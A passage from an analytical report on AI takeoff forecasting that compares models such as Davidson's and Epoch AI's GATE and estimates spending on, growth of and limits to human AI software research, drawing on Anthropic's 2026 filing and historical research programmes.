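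The ceilings have the same weakness. The limit on hardware research is based on the existing chip industry's ratio of research spending to sales. Companies might spend a much larger share of revenue on research if better chips became the main source of economic growth, or a smaller share if improvements became too expensive.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also criticizes the lack of validation and proposes starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicts the next ten years of AI progress. That would be a weak test of the whole model, because Davidson based his parameters partly on the same decade. The investment rules are easier to test separately, since they predict specific growth rates in spending.

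### What GATE does instead

*GATE* replaces the rules with an imaginary planner who divides the world's output among consumption, computing hardware, research into hardware, research into software, and other capital such as buildings and machines. The planner tries to maximize the wellbeing people get from consumption over time, giving less weight to later years. Epoch AI describes the core of the model as a feedback loop in which investment makes AI more capable, AI automates more work, and the extra output pays for further investment.

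Software improves according to the semi-endogenous law from the previous section, with a parallelisation penalty. The only hard limit on annual research spending is the size of the economy, but the planner stops well short of it, when another dollar would do more good spent on consumption, chips or machines than on software research. The penalty is one reason for this. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling research spending halves what the last dollar achieves.

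Users of GATE can also limit how far software can improve. The model then multiplies software's growth rate by the fraction of possible doublings that remain. If software could improve at most a millionfold, a thousandfold improvement would use up half the doublings and so halve the growth rate, on top of the usual diminishing returns. Research becomes a worse investment as software approaches the limit, so the planner has less reason to pay for it.

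This approach improves on Davidson's model by calculating the ceiling rather than assuming it. The share of output going to research depends on what research is worth, so it can change when AI becomes more useful or chips become more expensive. Researchers can also study how a tax or subsidy would change that share, which they can't do with fixed growth rates.

But the planner does not represent real investors well. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much effective compute will automate each task, so it never suddenly realizes what AI will be able to do. In an optional extension, the planner is unsure whether automation will stall at some point and learns more as training runs grow. Epoch AI expects this uncertainty to delay or reduce investment.

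The planner also counts the benefits of research to everyone, whereas a company counts only what it can earn. Epoch AI warns that this could make investment in the model much too high. Another optional extension corrects for this by making the planner undervalue research. If the correction factor is 4, the planner acts as though only a quarter of research spending had any effect. The user has to choose that factor, so the model keeps some of the arbitrariness of Davidson's rules.

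GATE also has no limit on how fast research spending can rise, so the planner can multiply software research spending overnight. The model does penalise rapid physical investment. Chips cost more the faster the planner buys them, and with an exponent of 3 in the cost formula, doubling an already fast pace of purchases can raise the bill almost fourfold. Buildings and machines have a milder penalty. The parallelisation penalty makes a large research effort less efficient, but the penalty is the same whether the effort grew over ten years or one week. In his case for a slow takeoff, Davidson notes that new people would need years before they added much to AI research.

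GATE's most serious omission for the question of the ceiling is that it doesn't separate human research from AI research. It adds up all spending on software research, and a dollar has the same effect whether it pays a person or runs an AI system. More capable AI improves software research only by making the world richer, which lets the planner spend more on research. A user therefore can't hold human research at a ceiling while AI research continues to grow.

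Epoch AI suggests lowering λ to represent research that depends on scarce people. This slows progress, but it reduces the returns to all research spending alike, so it can't represent a world where good researchers are scarce and AI labour is plentiful, which is what a ceiling would create.

GATE is also harder to use. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who reviewed it, found its parameters less intuitive to set than those of Davidson's model and its default values very different from what he considered likely. Davidson's model is the better starting point for studying the ceiling, despite its arbitrary numbers, because it treats human labour as a separate input. An improved version would let investors choose how many researchers to hire, as GATE lets them choose how much to spend, and would make faster hiring more expensive.

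### Models of a single company

AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, came with a separate takeoff forecast. The forecast starts from an AI system that can do the work of the best human programmers. It estimates how long people would need to reach each later milestone without help from AI or additional computation, then divides that time by how many times faster AI makes research. The calculation doesn't include world output, so it sets no ceiling on research as a share of world output.

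The number of researchers still matters because it affects how long people would need. In the previous section's example, progress that takes ten years while human research grows 25% a year takes 28 years after the ceiling, or 45 if annual spending stayed level. If AI made research 25 times as fast, these times would fall to about 5, 13 and 21 months. Forecasters who ask experts for a human-only estimate should therefore tell them how fast to assume the human workforce grows.

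Some simulations describe human work in more detail. *Pseudocode for the model*, an outline of a takeoff simulation, starts with 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own times for design, programming, running and analysis, measured in weeks at 2023 speed. In such a simulation, more staff would let a company do more experiments at once, but each experiment would take just as long.

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025 as a successor to its earlier forecasts, is closer to Davidson's approach. It uses coding work and experiment compute to calculate how many experiments a company can run, then adjusts for how well researchers choose them. AI takes over the coding first and gradually improves on human judgement about which experiments to try. Like Davidson's model, it takes the number of human researchers over time as an input. Holding that number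 constant from some point would show the effect of a ceiling on one company's researchers, but a leading company could keep hiring from its competitors after the worldwide number had stopped growing.

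## How much is spent on AI software research today, and how fast is it growing?

The leading AI laboratories probably pay the people who develop AI software about $20 billion a year, or 0.02% of world output. The true figure could easily be half or twice that, because most laboratories publish little about their staff. The definition matters even more, since counting every AI researcher roughly triples the figure and counting all software research multiplies it by about 20.

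In 2023, Davidson had to guess at annual spending ($10–20 billion), the number of good researchers (about 20,000) and growth before wake-up (20% a year). Better evidence now comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed it in October and added third-quarter results in November.

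### What Anthropic pays its people

Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employee compensation in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*), which implies about 5,300 employees. At that rate, annual compensation would be $6.8 billion, or $1.28 million per employee.

Press reports give lower headcounts for Anthropic, with about 2,300 employees in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025) and "more than 2,500" in August 2026 (Fore, 2026). The August figure was probably out of date, because with only 2,500 employees the same pay bill would average $227,000 a month each, more than twice what Kabir reports.

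Many of these employees sell products, support customers or run the business. If half of Anthropic's employees work on AI software and earn the average, that is about 2,650 people, who cost $3.4 billion a year. The cost would be $2.3 billion if a third of employees did this work and $4.5 billion if two-thirds did. Researchers probably earn more than the average employee, so they likely account for a larger share of pay than of headcount.

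### Pay can rise without adding research

Much of Anthropic's staff pay is probably in shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives an adjusted operating margin of 15% on revenue of $17 billion, or a profit of about $2.5 billion before share-based pay and certain charitable charges. Including those, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, so the two together came to about $3.1 billion.

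Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes $2.0 billion of this to Anthropic's programme for matching employee donations. The remaining $1.1 billion is probably mostly share-based pay. The high average suggests that Kabir's total includes this share-based pay. If so, shares make up about two-thirds of pay, and the average employee costs about $450,000 a year in cash.

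The shares are a real cost to Anthropic's existing owners, so they belong in any measure of how much investors will give up for research, but they are a poor measure of how much research people do. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company. An employee who held shares throughout became much richer without doing any more work. A rival who wants to hire that employee has to match the gain on any shares the employee would forfeit, which raises pay across the industry.

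The donation programme is an even clearer case. It cost more in one quarter than all employee compensation, so counting it as research spending would more than double the apparent cost of Anthropic's staff without adding any researchers. Competition for famous researchers similarly inflates spending. Kabir mentions one who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. At Anthropic's average compensation, $1 billion would pay about 780 people for a year.

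Headcount is therefore the better measure of human research input where data are available, although it doesn't account for differences in ability. Comparing research with world output still requires spending data.

### Computation costs more than people

Anthropic spends almost six times as much on computation as on its employees. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost it $9.9 billion, more than half of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses, and employee compensation made up about a tenth.

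The quarterly figures below combine several accounts of the filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives totals for the first half of each year, and Sacra gives totals for the first nine months. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives the figure for the second quarter of 2026. The figure for the first quarter of 2025 is calculated from the ratio in Parekh's *AI* (2026) of $2.51 spent on computation for each dollar of revenue. The remaining quarterly figures are calculated by subtraction.

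| Quarter | Anthropic's spending on computation, 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0.9 billion | $3.4 billion | 3.6-fold |
| Second | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion | 4.0-fold |
| Third | $2.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 4.8-fold |

Only part of this computation goes to research, and Anthropic's published total doesn't show how much. Sacra warns that, for the same reason, dividing revenue by the total doesn't give a profit margin on serving customers.

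In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $944 million on computation and had $376 million in revenue. Unless it served its customers at a loss, at least 60% of the computation went to research, training and other uses that brought in no revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, it was spending only 48 cents on computation per dollar of revenue. Serving customers could in principle have used all of that computation, so the same method no longer gives a minimum for the other uses.

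A weaker source suggests a similar share for 2025 as a whole. The anonymous *Private Company Research Note* reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year, a figure it attributes to leaked documents. That would be 55% of Anthropic's total computation spending of about $7.4 billion. "Training" may include experiments as well as final runs.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computation in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and for training models that OpenAI never released, rather than for the final training runs of released models.

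If experiments used just a tenth of Anthropic's computation in the third quarter of 2026, they cost $1 billion, compared with $850 million for half its pay bill. Experiments probably used several times that much computation. Adding the cost of all Anthropic's computation to its pay gives $46 billion a year for this one company, more than twice the estimate for human research at all the leading laboratories.

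Computation is also growing faster than staff. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computation rose from about $1.3 million per employee in the last quarter of 2025 to $1.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. The amount of computation grew less than the spending, because Anthropic also paid higher prices. Rijo quotes the company's explanation that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill went on short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones.

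Outsiders can't easily correct for these prices. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) point out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays Amazon, Google or Microsoft, even though firms that sell it computing power also finance it. A discount or markup between these companies would change the apparent cost of research but not the amount of research done.

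The gap between spending on compute and spending on staff pay will probably widen. Sacra reports that Anthropic has committed to pay $69.8 billion in the year from October 2026, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. That is about ten times what it currently spends on staff pay each year.

### OpenAI, Google and the Chinese laboratories

OpenAI's costs have a similar structure. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in total costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computation. The rest covers pay along with other suppliers, marketing and all other expenses, so it is only a very loose upper limit on what OpenAI spends on researchers.

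The Information reported in 2025 that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of that year, but this figure also includes computation. The publication also reported share-based pay of nearly $2.5 billion for the same six months. That is slightly more than Anthropic's estimated rate a year later, which suggests that OpenAI spends at least as much on people as Anthropic does.

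Google's spending is harder to isolate. Google DeepMind's British accounts leave out the researchers Google employs elsewhere. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported spending $49 billion on research and development in 2024, but that also paid for work on search, phones and self-driving cars. Google also owns many of its data centres, so the cost of its computation first appears as capital spending and then as depreciation over several years. Anthropic mostly rents, and according to Tully its capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. Two laboratories could therefore report very different expenses for the same research.

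Chinese laboratories publish even less about their spending on staff. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the final training of its V3 model cost $5.6 million at market rental prices for chips. DeepSeek stated that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and it also excluded salaries, but some commentators treated it as the full cost of developing the model. A dollar generally buys more researchers in China than in San Francisco because pay is lower, so comparing spending alone understates China's contribution.

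The best available estimate for all the leading laboratories is therefore a multiple of Anthropic's. If the others together do five times as much human research as Anthropic, the total would be about 16,000 people, costing $20 billion a year. If the whole group, including Anthropic, were four to eight times Anthropic's size, and a third to two-thirds of staff worked on AI software, the total would range from 7,000 people costing $9 billion a year to 28,000 people costing $36 billion. The number of people is more likely to be too low than too high, since most laboratories pay less than Anthropic.

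The estimate would be much lower if it counted only cash, at about $7 billion a year if shares make up two-thirds of researchers' pay at every laboratory. At 25% annual growth, spending would take almost five years longer to reach any given ceiling if it started from the cash figure.

### Three definitions of the field

The narrowest definition of the field includes only people who work on AI software at the leading laboratories. They have the most experiment compute and develop the most capable models, so their work probably contributes most to progress at the frontier. But this definition excludes methods developed elsewhere. Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, but many later refinements came from universities and smaller companies.

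A broader definition covers all AI research, including work at universities, start-ups, government institutes and the AI departments of other companies. No one has a reliable count of the people doing this work. If there are 200,000 of them at an average cost of $300,000 each, the total is $60 billion a year. The assumed average cost is well below Anthropic's because academics and most corporate researchers earn far less. The total is within the wider of the two ranges in *Takeoff speeds report*, which goes up to $100 billion.

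The broadest definition includes all software research, whether or not it concerns AI. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft alone reported spending about $123 billion on research and development in their 2024 financial years, some of it on hardware. Davidson put worldwide spending on research and development of every kind at about $2 trillion a year. If a fifth of that goes to software, the total is $400 billion, which would employ about 2.7 million people at $150,000 each. Most of them do nothing to improve AI today, but AI companies could retrain them more easily than anyone else.

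| Definition | Spending on people per year | People | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI laboratories | $20 billion | 16,000 | 0.02% |
| All AI research | $60 billion | 200,000 | 0.06% |
| All software research | $400 billion | 2.7 million | 0.4% |

The shares assume world output of $100 trillion, the round figure used in earlier sections. Actual output is now somewhat higher, so the true shares are slightly lower. The first row extrapolates from one company's accounts, while the other two depend mainly on assumed headcounts and costs. All of these figures are therefore accurate only to within about a factor of two.

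The right definition for the growth law includes the people whose work produces the measured improvement in software. If researchers measure the efficiency of the best models, the first two definitions are reasonable. The third is too broad, because someone who writes accounting software doesn't make AI training more efficient. The third definition is more useful for estimating how far AI research could expand before it had to recruit from outside the software industry. By these estimates, AI research could grow almost sevenfold.

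### How fast is each field growing?

Headcounts at individual laboratories have grown very fast. Fortune reports that Anthropic went from about 500 employees in late 2023 to 2,300 two years later, a continuous growth rate of 76% a year. Its headcount then reached 5,300 by the third quarter of 2026, which implies a continuous rate of about 120% a year. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, an earlier count, found that in one year Anthropic had grown from 85 employees to 300 and OpenAI from 375 to 770.

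These rates overstate the growth of research at the laboratories as a group. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the most successful companies in the industry, and both started small, while Google and Meta already had large research departments. Much of the recent hiring must also have been for sales and customer support, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times that of a year earlier. A reasonable guess is that the group's number of researchers grows 40% a year and its spending on them grows 60%. If the number of researchers has grown 40% a year since 2022, the laboratories had about 3,200 that year.

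Spending in the broader fields is growing more slowly. The combined research and development spending of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft grew about 11% a year between their 2022 and 2024 financial years, so 10% is a plausible growth rate for all software research. The growth rate for AI research as a whole should fall between that and the laboratories' rate. There is no direct measurement, so the table uses an assumed rate of 25%, which is also Davidson's rate after wake-up.

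The last two columns show how long each field's spending would take to reach 1% of world output if the economy grows 3% a year. One uses each field's own growth rate, and the other uses a 25% growth rate for every field.

| Definition | Growth of spending | Years to 1% of output at that rate | Years to 1% of output at 25% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI laboratories | 60% | 7 | 18 |
| All AI research | 25% | 13 | 13 |
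| All software research | 10% | 13 | 4 |

If spending grows at the same rate under every definition of the field, the choice of definition changes the date at which it reaches the ceiling of 1% of output by almost 14 years. The leading laboratories are furthest from the ceiling because they start with the smallest share. If each definition has its own growth rate, the order reverses and the leading laboratories reach 1% first. Combining a broad starting figure with the leading laboratories' growth rate gives a date that is much too early. For example, spending that starts at $400 billion and grows 60% a year would reach 1% of output in under two years.

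These separate rates can't all continue for long, however. At these rates, the leading laboratories would spend more than all of AI research after about three years, which is impossible because they are part of it. Either their growth has to slow or it has to raise the growth rate of the whole field. Which happens depends partly on where the laboratories find new staff. Hiring a professor, for example, adds a researcher under the narrow definition but not under the broader one.

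Such a move can still speed up progress, because the professor may gain access to far more experiment compute. But the supply of professors is limited, and once most of the best AI researchers work at the laboratories, further growth has to come from newly trained people or people from other occupations. The laboratories' current growth rate is therefore weak evidence of how fast human research can grow over a decade.

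A forecast also has to count the same kinds of spending in its ceiling as in its starting figure. If the ceiling for the leading laboratories were 1% of economic output, their spending could grow 50-fold relative to the economy. If the same ceiling covered all software research, total spending on it could grow only 2.5-fold. AI research could still grow about 17-fold under that broader ceiling, but only if it eventually displaced all other software research.

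### How good were Davidson's guesses?

Davidson's spending figure of $10–20 billion fits the broader definition of AI research better than the narrow one. If the field spends $60 billion in 2026 and spending has grown 25% a year, it spent about $22 billion in 2022, just above his range. The leading laboratories would have spent only about $2 billion that year.

His number of researchers fits the narrow definition better. The laboratories probably have about 16,000 researchers now, close to his 20,000, while all AI research employs perhaps ten times that many. The mismatch may arise because he counted only good researchers. His two guesses imply an average cost of $500,000 to $1 million per researcher, which is closer to pay at a leading laboratory than across the field.

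The new evidence differs most from his assumptions about the growth rate. At 20% a year, spending of $10–20 billion in 2022 would have reached $22–45 billion by 2026. That range lies between the current estimates for the laboratories and for all AI research, so his estimate of the level of spending still looks reasonable. But the laboratories' spending has probably grown about three times as fast as he assumed, and their headcount about twice as fast. He expected spending to grow only 25% a year even after wake-up.

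Fast growth from a small base can produce the same total spending as slow growth from a large one, but future spending will differ if those rates continue. If spending at the laboratories keeps growing 60% a year, their share of world output will double every 15 months, compared with about every three years under slower growth. Getting the starting figure wrong by a factor of two would then shift the date of any ceiling by only 15 months.

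## How much money and how many people could software research absorb?

The world spends about 2% of its output on research and development, and roughly 0.06% on pay for people who work on AI. AI research could therefore grow many times over by taking money from other research, and further if total research spending rose. How far it can grow depends on how much societies will spend on research and whether the extra money brings in more people or only raises the pay of those already in the field.

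### Has the research share stopped rising?

WIPO's *End of Year Edition* (2025), from the UN agency for intellectual property, puts world research spending at 1.48% of output in 2000, 1.6% in 2010 and about 2% in 2024. That share grew about 1.3% a year, while Davidson's projection for AI software requires its share to grow 22% a year.

The share of world GDP spent on research and development has hardly changed recently. *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (UN Statistics Division, 2026) gives 1.92% for both 2022 and 2023. The OECD (2026), a group of mostly rich countries, reports that its members' combined share has been 2.7% since 2020. WIPO also finds little change between 2023 and 2024, but this is partly because it assumes that countries without new figures kept their last known share.

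A few flat years are weak evidence of a ceiling, as American history shows. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026), from NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, reports that federally funded research peaked at 1.86% of GDP in 1964 and had fallen to 0.63% by 2024. Total American research spending fell from about 2.8% of GDP to 2.1% by the late 1970s, but it later reached a new high because business-funded research rose from under 1% of GDP in the 1960s to 2.54% in 2024.

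| Economy | Research share in earlier years | Share in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| World | 1.5% (2000) | 2.0% |
| OECD | 2.7% (2020) | 2.7% |
| European Union | 2.1% (2020) | 2.1% |
| United States | 1.3% (1953), 2.8% (1964) | 3.4% |
| South Korea | about 2% (2000) | 5.1% |
| Israel | about 4% (2000) | 6.8% |

Even so, the United States took 60 years to rise 0.6 percentage points above its 1964 peak. The latest US figures are also slightly too low to compare directly with earlier ones, because in 2023 some companies stopped reporting expenses that did not meet the official definition of research.

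Official statistics define research broadly. NCSES's *U.S. R&D-to-GDP Ratio Reached 3.43% in 2022, Driven by Experimental Development* attributes most of the rise in the ratio since 2010 to experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into new products and processes and grew from 1.67% to 2.31% of GDP. Much of the engineering at AI companies would count as experimental development, so the national shares are a fair comparison for AI software research.

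South Korea and Israel show that a modern economy can spend 5% or more of its output on research (WIPO puts their shares at 5.3% and 6.3%). But both are small countries that sell the results of their research to the rest of the world, which the world as a whole can't do. Korea also took more than two decades to go from 2% to 5%.

No statistical agency publishes a world total for software research. The nearest figures come from the OECD's *The case for timely business R&D data* (2026), which follows 60 of the largest corporate spenders on research. Software and computer services companies accounted for 20% of this group's research spending in 2018 and 35% in 2025. The 60 companies account for about 46% of research spending by the world's top 2,000 corporate spenders, so the software companies among them account for about 16%. This is consistent with the guess that a fifth of all research spending,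 or 0.4% of world output, goes to software. However, these companies also develop hardware, and their research spending includes equipment as well as pay.

Over the same seven years, car and aerospace companies' share fell from 27% to 17%. In 2025, research spending grew almost 15% after inflation at the software companies, compared with 6% for the whole group. Research money can evidently move between industries much faster than the total grows, so AI research could expand for some time even if the world kept spending 2% of its output on research.

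### How far have crash programmes gone?

*The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a report for Congress, compares two of the American government's largest technology programs. Annual spending on each peaked at about 0.4% of GDP. The Manhattan Project cost about $0.9 billion in 1944, when American GDP was about $220 billion, and Apollo cost about $3 billion in 1966, when GDP was about $800 billion.

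Most of this money did not pay for research staff. The Manhattan Project spent most of its budget building and running plants that made uranium and plutonium, and Apollo had to build rockets. The United States produced only about two-fifths of world output in 1966, so Apollo's spending peaked at about 0.15% of world output. AI companies already spend more than that share on chips and data centres. They still spend well below it on researchers' pay, but perhaps no less than Apollo spent on paying its researchers.

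The Manhattan Project reached its peak within about two years of starting in earnest. A government that feared losing a race could presumably increase spending on AI research just as abruptly, so spending could jump to its ceiling rather than rise gradually.

Longer expansions have been slower. *Takeoff speeds report* collects growth rates for American research after the Second World War, and the table adds two derived from the NCSES and WIPO data. All the rates are continuous and adjusted for inflation.

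| Research programme | Period | Growth per year | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence research | 1950–1962 | 15% | 6-fold |
| US civilian research | 1950–1966 | 17% | 15-fold |
| US space research | 1954–1966 | 36% | 75-fold |
| All research funded by the US government | 1953–1964 | 12% | 4-fold |
| All research in China | 2000–2024 | 12% | 19-fold |

Only space research grew faster than the 25% a year that Davidson expects for AI software, and it started from a very small base. Davidson uses the growth of space research as a rough upper limit for chip research, and writes that he would be surprised by growth above 35%. Spending on researchers at the leading AI laboratories is already growing faster than that, at perhaps 60% a year, but it also started small. China's growth is impressive because a whole country sustained it for 24 years, though much of it came from growth in the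 economy rather than from an increase in research's share of the economy.

The American programmes also show that spending may not stay at its peak. Federal research funding fell by a fifth after inflation between 1966 and 1975, according to NCSES, once the Moon landings had succeeded and other priorities took over. The usual assumption that spending at the ceiling grows as fast as the economy is therefore somewhat optimistic for the years after a boom.

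### How much would societies pay?

The case for a low ceiling starts from the size of existing research, which takes about 2% of world output. Spending another 1% on human research on AI software would equal half of what the world now spends on all research, including medicine, energy and defence. Either those fields would have to shrink or the share of output spent on research would have to rise by up to half, and the last increase of that size began before 2000. Past crash programmes suggest that a country in a national emergency can spend an extra few tenths of a percent of GDP on research towards one goal. During the Cold War, all US federal research spending, including weapons and space, peaked at less than 2% of US GDP.

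That history may be a poor guide, because no earlier technology seemed likely to do most human work. Wages are about 60% of world output, so AI that took over a tenth of paid work at little cost would free labour worth about 6% of output every year. Research costing 2% of output a year for ten years would pay for itself in a little over three years.

Companies also seem able to pay for much more intangible investment than the research statistics suggest. The Jordan Times' *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level* reports that this investment came to 15.6% of GDP in the United States in 2025 and 17.4% in Sweden. The category is much wider than research, since it also includes assets such as brands, designs and staff training. A company convinced that AI was its best opportunity could redirect some of that money. But intangible investment worldwide has grown only 3.5% a year since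 2008, so the amount rich economies spend on it doesn't show how quickly they could change.

The high case is weak because a large prize justifies spending on AI, but not necessarily on people. An AI company will hire another researcher only if the researcher adds more than spending the same money on chips would. As a rough estimate from Anthropic's accounts, if half its staff work on AI software, their pay equals about 9% of what the company spends on computation. If the world spent 10% of its output on computation, the limit in Davidson's model, the same ratio would put spending on human software research at about 0.9% of output.

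Even 0.9% is probably too high, because Anthropic's spending on computation is growing faster than its staff. For the ceiling to reach 2% or more, companies would have to shift spending back towards people, or governments would have to pay for research that companies would not. Companies could shift back if a lack of good ideas turned out to be holding back experiments. But spending on people seems more likely to level off well before spending on chips does.

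### When higher spending only raises pay

If no one new could join a field, doubling its budget would only double its researchers' pay. The supply of researchers is never completely fixed, but it can be close to fixed for several years. Most research spending goes on salaries. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used American survey data and found that when the government spent more on research, scientists' and engineers' pay rose significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such policies produce may be 30% to 50% too high. On those numbers, about a quarter to a third of the apparent extra research was only higher pay.

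Engineers' pay seems to have risen at least partly because of research budgets. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a newspaper-style column about the results, reports that aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers gained when defence spending rose, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. A general boom in engineering would have raised pay for both groups.

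Goolsbee also points out that employers who receive no government money have to match the higher pay, so they hire fewer people, and the resulting drop in private research offsets part of the increase in public research. Similarly, when AI laboratories bid up salaries, universities and smaller companies lose staff or leave posts empty, so AI research as a whole grows less than the laboratories do.

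Dutch evidence supports the same conclusion. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a tax scheme that paid part of the wages of research staff between 1997 and 2004. When the subsidised fraction of the wage rose by 10%, researchers' pay rose by about 2%, and by 2.4% in the long run. The long-run effect should have been smaller than the immediate one if higher pay had quickly drawn in new researchers. However, a shortage of researchers may not fully explain the rise in pay, because staff can also bargain for a share of a subsidy when there are plenty of qualified applicants.

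The competition for AI researchers is an extreme case. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That summer The New York Times reported that Meta had recruited a 24-year-old researcher for about $250 million over four years. Pay was still rising in 2026, when average pay at Anthropic reached about $107,000 a month, though much of that was probably shares.

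When Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, the total number of researchers stays the same. Paying fifty researchers $100 million a year each would cost $5 billion, a quarter of what all the leading laboratories probably pay their research staff, without necessarily adding anyone to the field. These offers can still make sense for the company, because a researcher who makes $10 billion worth of computation 1% more productive saves it $100 million. The pay of the best researchers therefore rises with the amount of computation they direct. This lets spending on researchers grow for a long time, but much of the growth buys no extra research.

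These packages are weak evidence about the supply of ordinary researchers. Spending on people at the leading laboratories is probably growing 60% a year and their number 40%. If so, a third of the growth in spending goes into higher pay, which is at the top of the range implied by Goolsbee's figures. Worldwide, nearly all the growth in research spending between 2015 and 2023 went into additional people, since spending grew 4.9% a year after inflation and the number of researchers grew 4.4%, according to the UN Statistics Division. Universities have time to train researchers at that pace, though some of the difference from the leading laboratories also reflects the shift of research to Asian countries where pay is lower.

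### How quickly can people move into a field?

Training new researchers from the start is too slow for a field that grows as fast as AI. If training takes five years, as a doctorate often does, everyone who will qualify in the next five years must already be in training. A field growing 25% a year would therefore need about 2.5 trainees now for every working researcher. At 40% a year it would need more than six, which is far more than existing researchers could supervise.

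Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, criticised the American government for subsidising demand for scientists without considering whether the education system would supply more of them. AI companies are now creating demand on a similar scale, and they have even less influence than the government over how many students universities admit.

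Retraining people from neighbouring fields is much quicker. If a physicist or programmer needs only a year to become useful, growth of 25% a year requires 0.28 trainees per researcher, and 40% requires about 0.5. This is how AI has expanded so fast, and it can continue as long as there are suitable people left to recruit. There are now perhaps 200,000 AI researchers and 2.7 million people in software research of all kinds.

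The covid-19 pandemic shows how many scientists will change subject when the reason is strong enough. The number of papers on the disease grew almost 100-fold between January and June 2020, according to *Takeoff speeds report*. John Ioannidis and colleagues later counted more than 700,000 people who had contributed to a covid paper by August 2021. That is equal to about 6% of the world's 12 million full-time-equivalent researchers, although many of them contributed to a single paper and then returned to their usual work.

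Davidson treats the surge as evidence that scientists are more able and willing to move to new topics than he had thought, but he doubts that the new authors added nearly as much as existing experts. Later research supports that doubt. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues found that papers, including those on covid, tend to have less impact the further their authors have moved from their earlier work.

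Software research may be easier to join than virology. A newcomer can test an idea in hours, much of the necessary knowledge is public, and millions of people can already program. But newcomers need compute for experiments, and if a laboratory has a fixed amount, adding people leaves less for each. The pandemic was also a temporary emergency that required a few months of work from most scientists. Persuading scientists to leave their field for good is harder, although AI companies can offer far more money than covid research did.

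### How much do extra researchers add?

Even if newcomers were as able as existing researchers, effective work would grow proportionally less than the number of researchers because of the parallelisation penalty, whose size depends on the exponent λ. Ten times as many researchers do ten times as much effective work each year if λ is 1, 5.6 times as much if it is 0.75, and 3.2 times as much if it is 0.5.

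From long-run growth data, researchers can estimate only the product of λ and r. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a well-known estimate of 0.32 for the American economy, which fits λ = 1 with r = 0.32 just as well as λ = 0.5 with r = 0.64. To estimate them separately, researchers need cases where effort changes too quickly for the easier discoveries to run out, or comparisons between organisations of different sizes at the same time.

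Comparisons between companies suggest a heavy penalty. The economist Samuel Kortum reviewed such studies in 1993 and reported that a 10% increase in a company's research spending is associated with only 1% to 6% more patents. But patents are a poor measure of progress, because a large company may produce fewer but more valuable ones, or may not patent everything. Some of the extra spending would also have gone into higher pay, which makes the penalty look worse than it is. For these reasons, economists who build growth models often choose a milder value, such as 0.75, or leave the penalty out.

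Studies of single companies also miss duplication between companies, which could be severe in AI. The leading laboratories keep many of their methods secret, so several of them probably pay for the same discovery. A sixth laboratory that repeats experiments five others have already done adds nothing to the best available software. Staff who change employers take some of what they know with them, which reduces the waste and is one social benefit of laboratories competing for staff on pay.

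A value between 0.5 and 1 is reasonable for AI software, with 0.75 as a central guess. No one has measured it directly. The best test would be to observe a laboratory that suddenly doubled its research staff while keeping experiment compute per person unchanged, but companies usually expand staff and compute gradually and publish little about either.

### What sets the limit in the long run?

AI research can't recruit from other fields forever, so its growth eventually depends on how many researchers the world has. According to the UN, there were 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023, up from 1,141 in 2015. As Jones argued for the United States, this proportion has to level off at some point.

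The proportion of people who work as researchers could still rise a lot. Europe and Northern America have 4,358 researchers per million people, compared with 2,100 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, 353 in Central and Southern Asia, and 88 in sub-Saharan Africa. If the whole world matched Europe and Northern America, there would be about 35 million researchers, nearly three times as many as now. Women make up only 36% of researchers in Europe and Northern America, and if as many women as men also became researchers, the total would rise to about 45 million.

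This is the reserve of missed talent that Jones describes, and it is worth almost two doublings. AI research would use it up in under six years if it grew 25% a year. The world's research workforce would take about 31 years to grow by the same amount at its present rate of 4.4% a year. Better schools in India or Nigeria could raise the ceiling on AI research substantially over a generation, but not fast enough to keep up with the field's recent growth.

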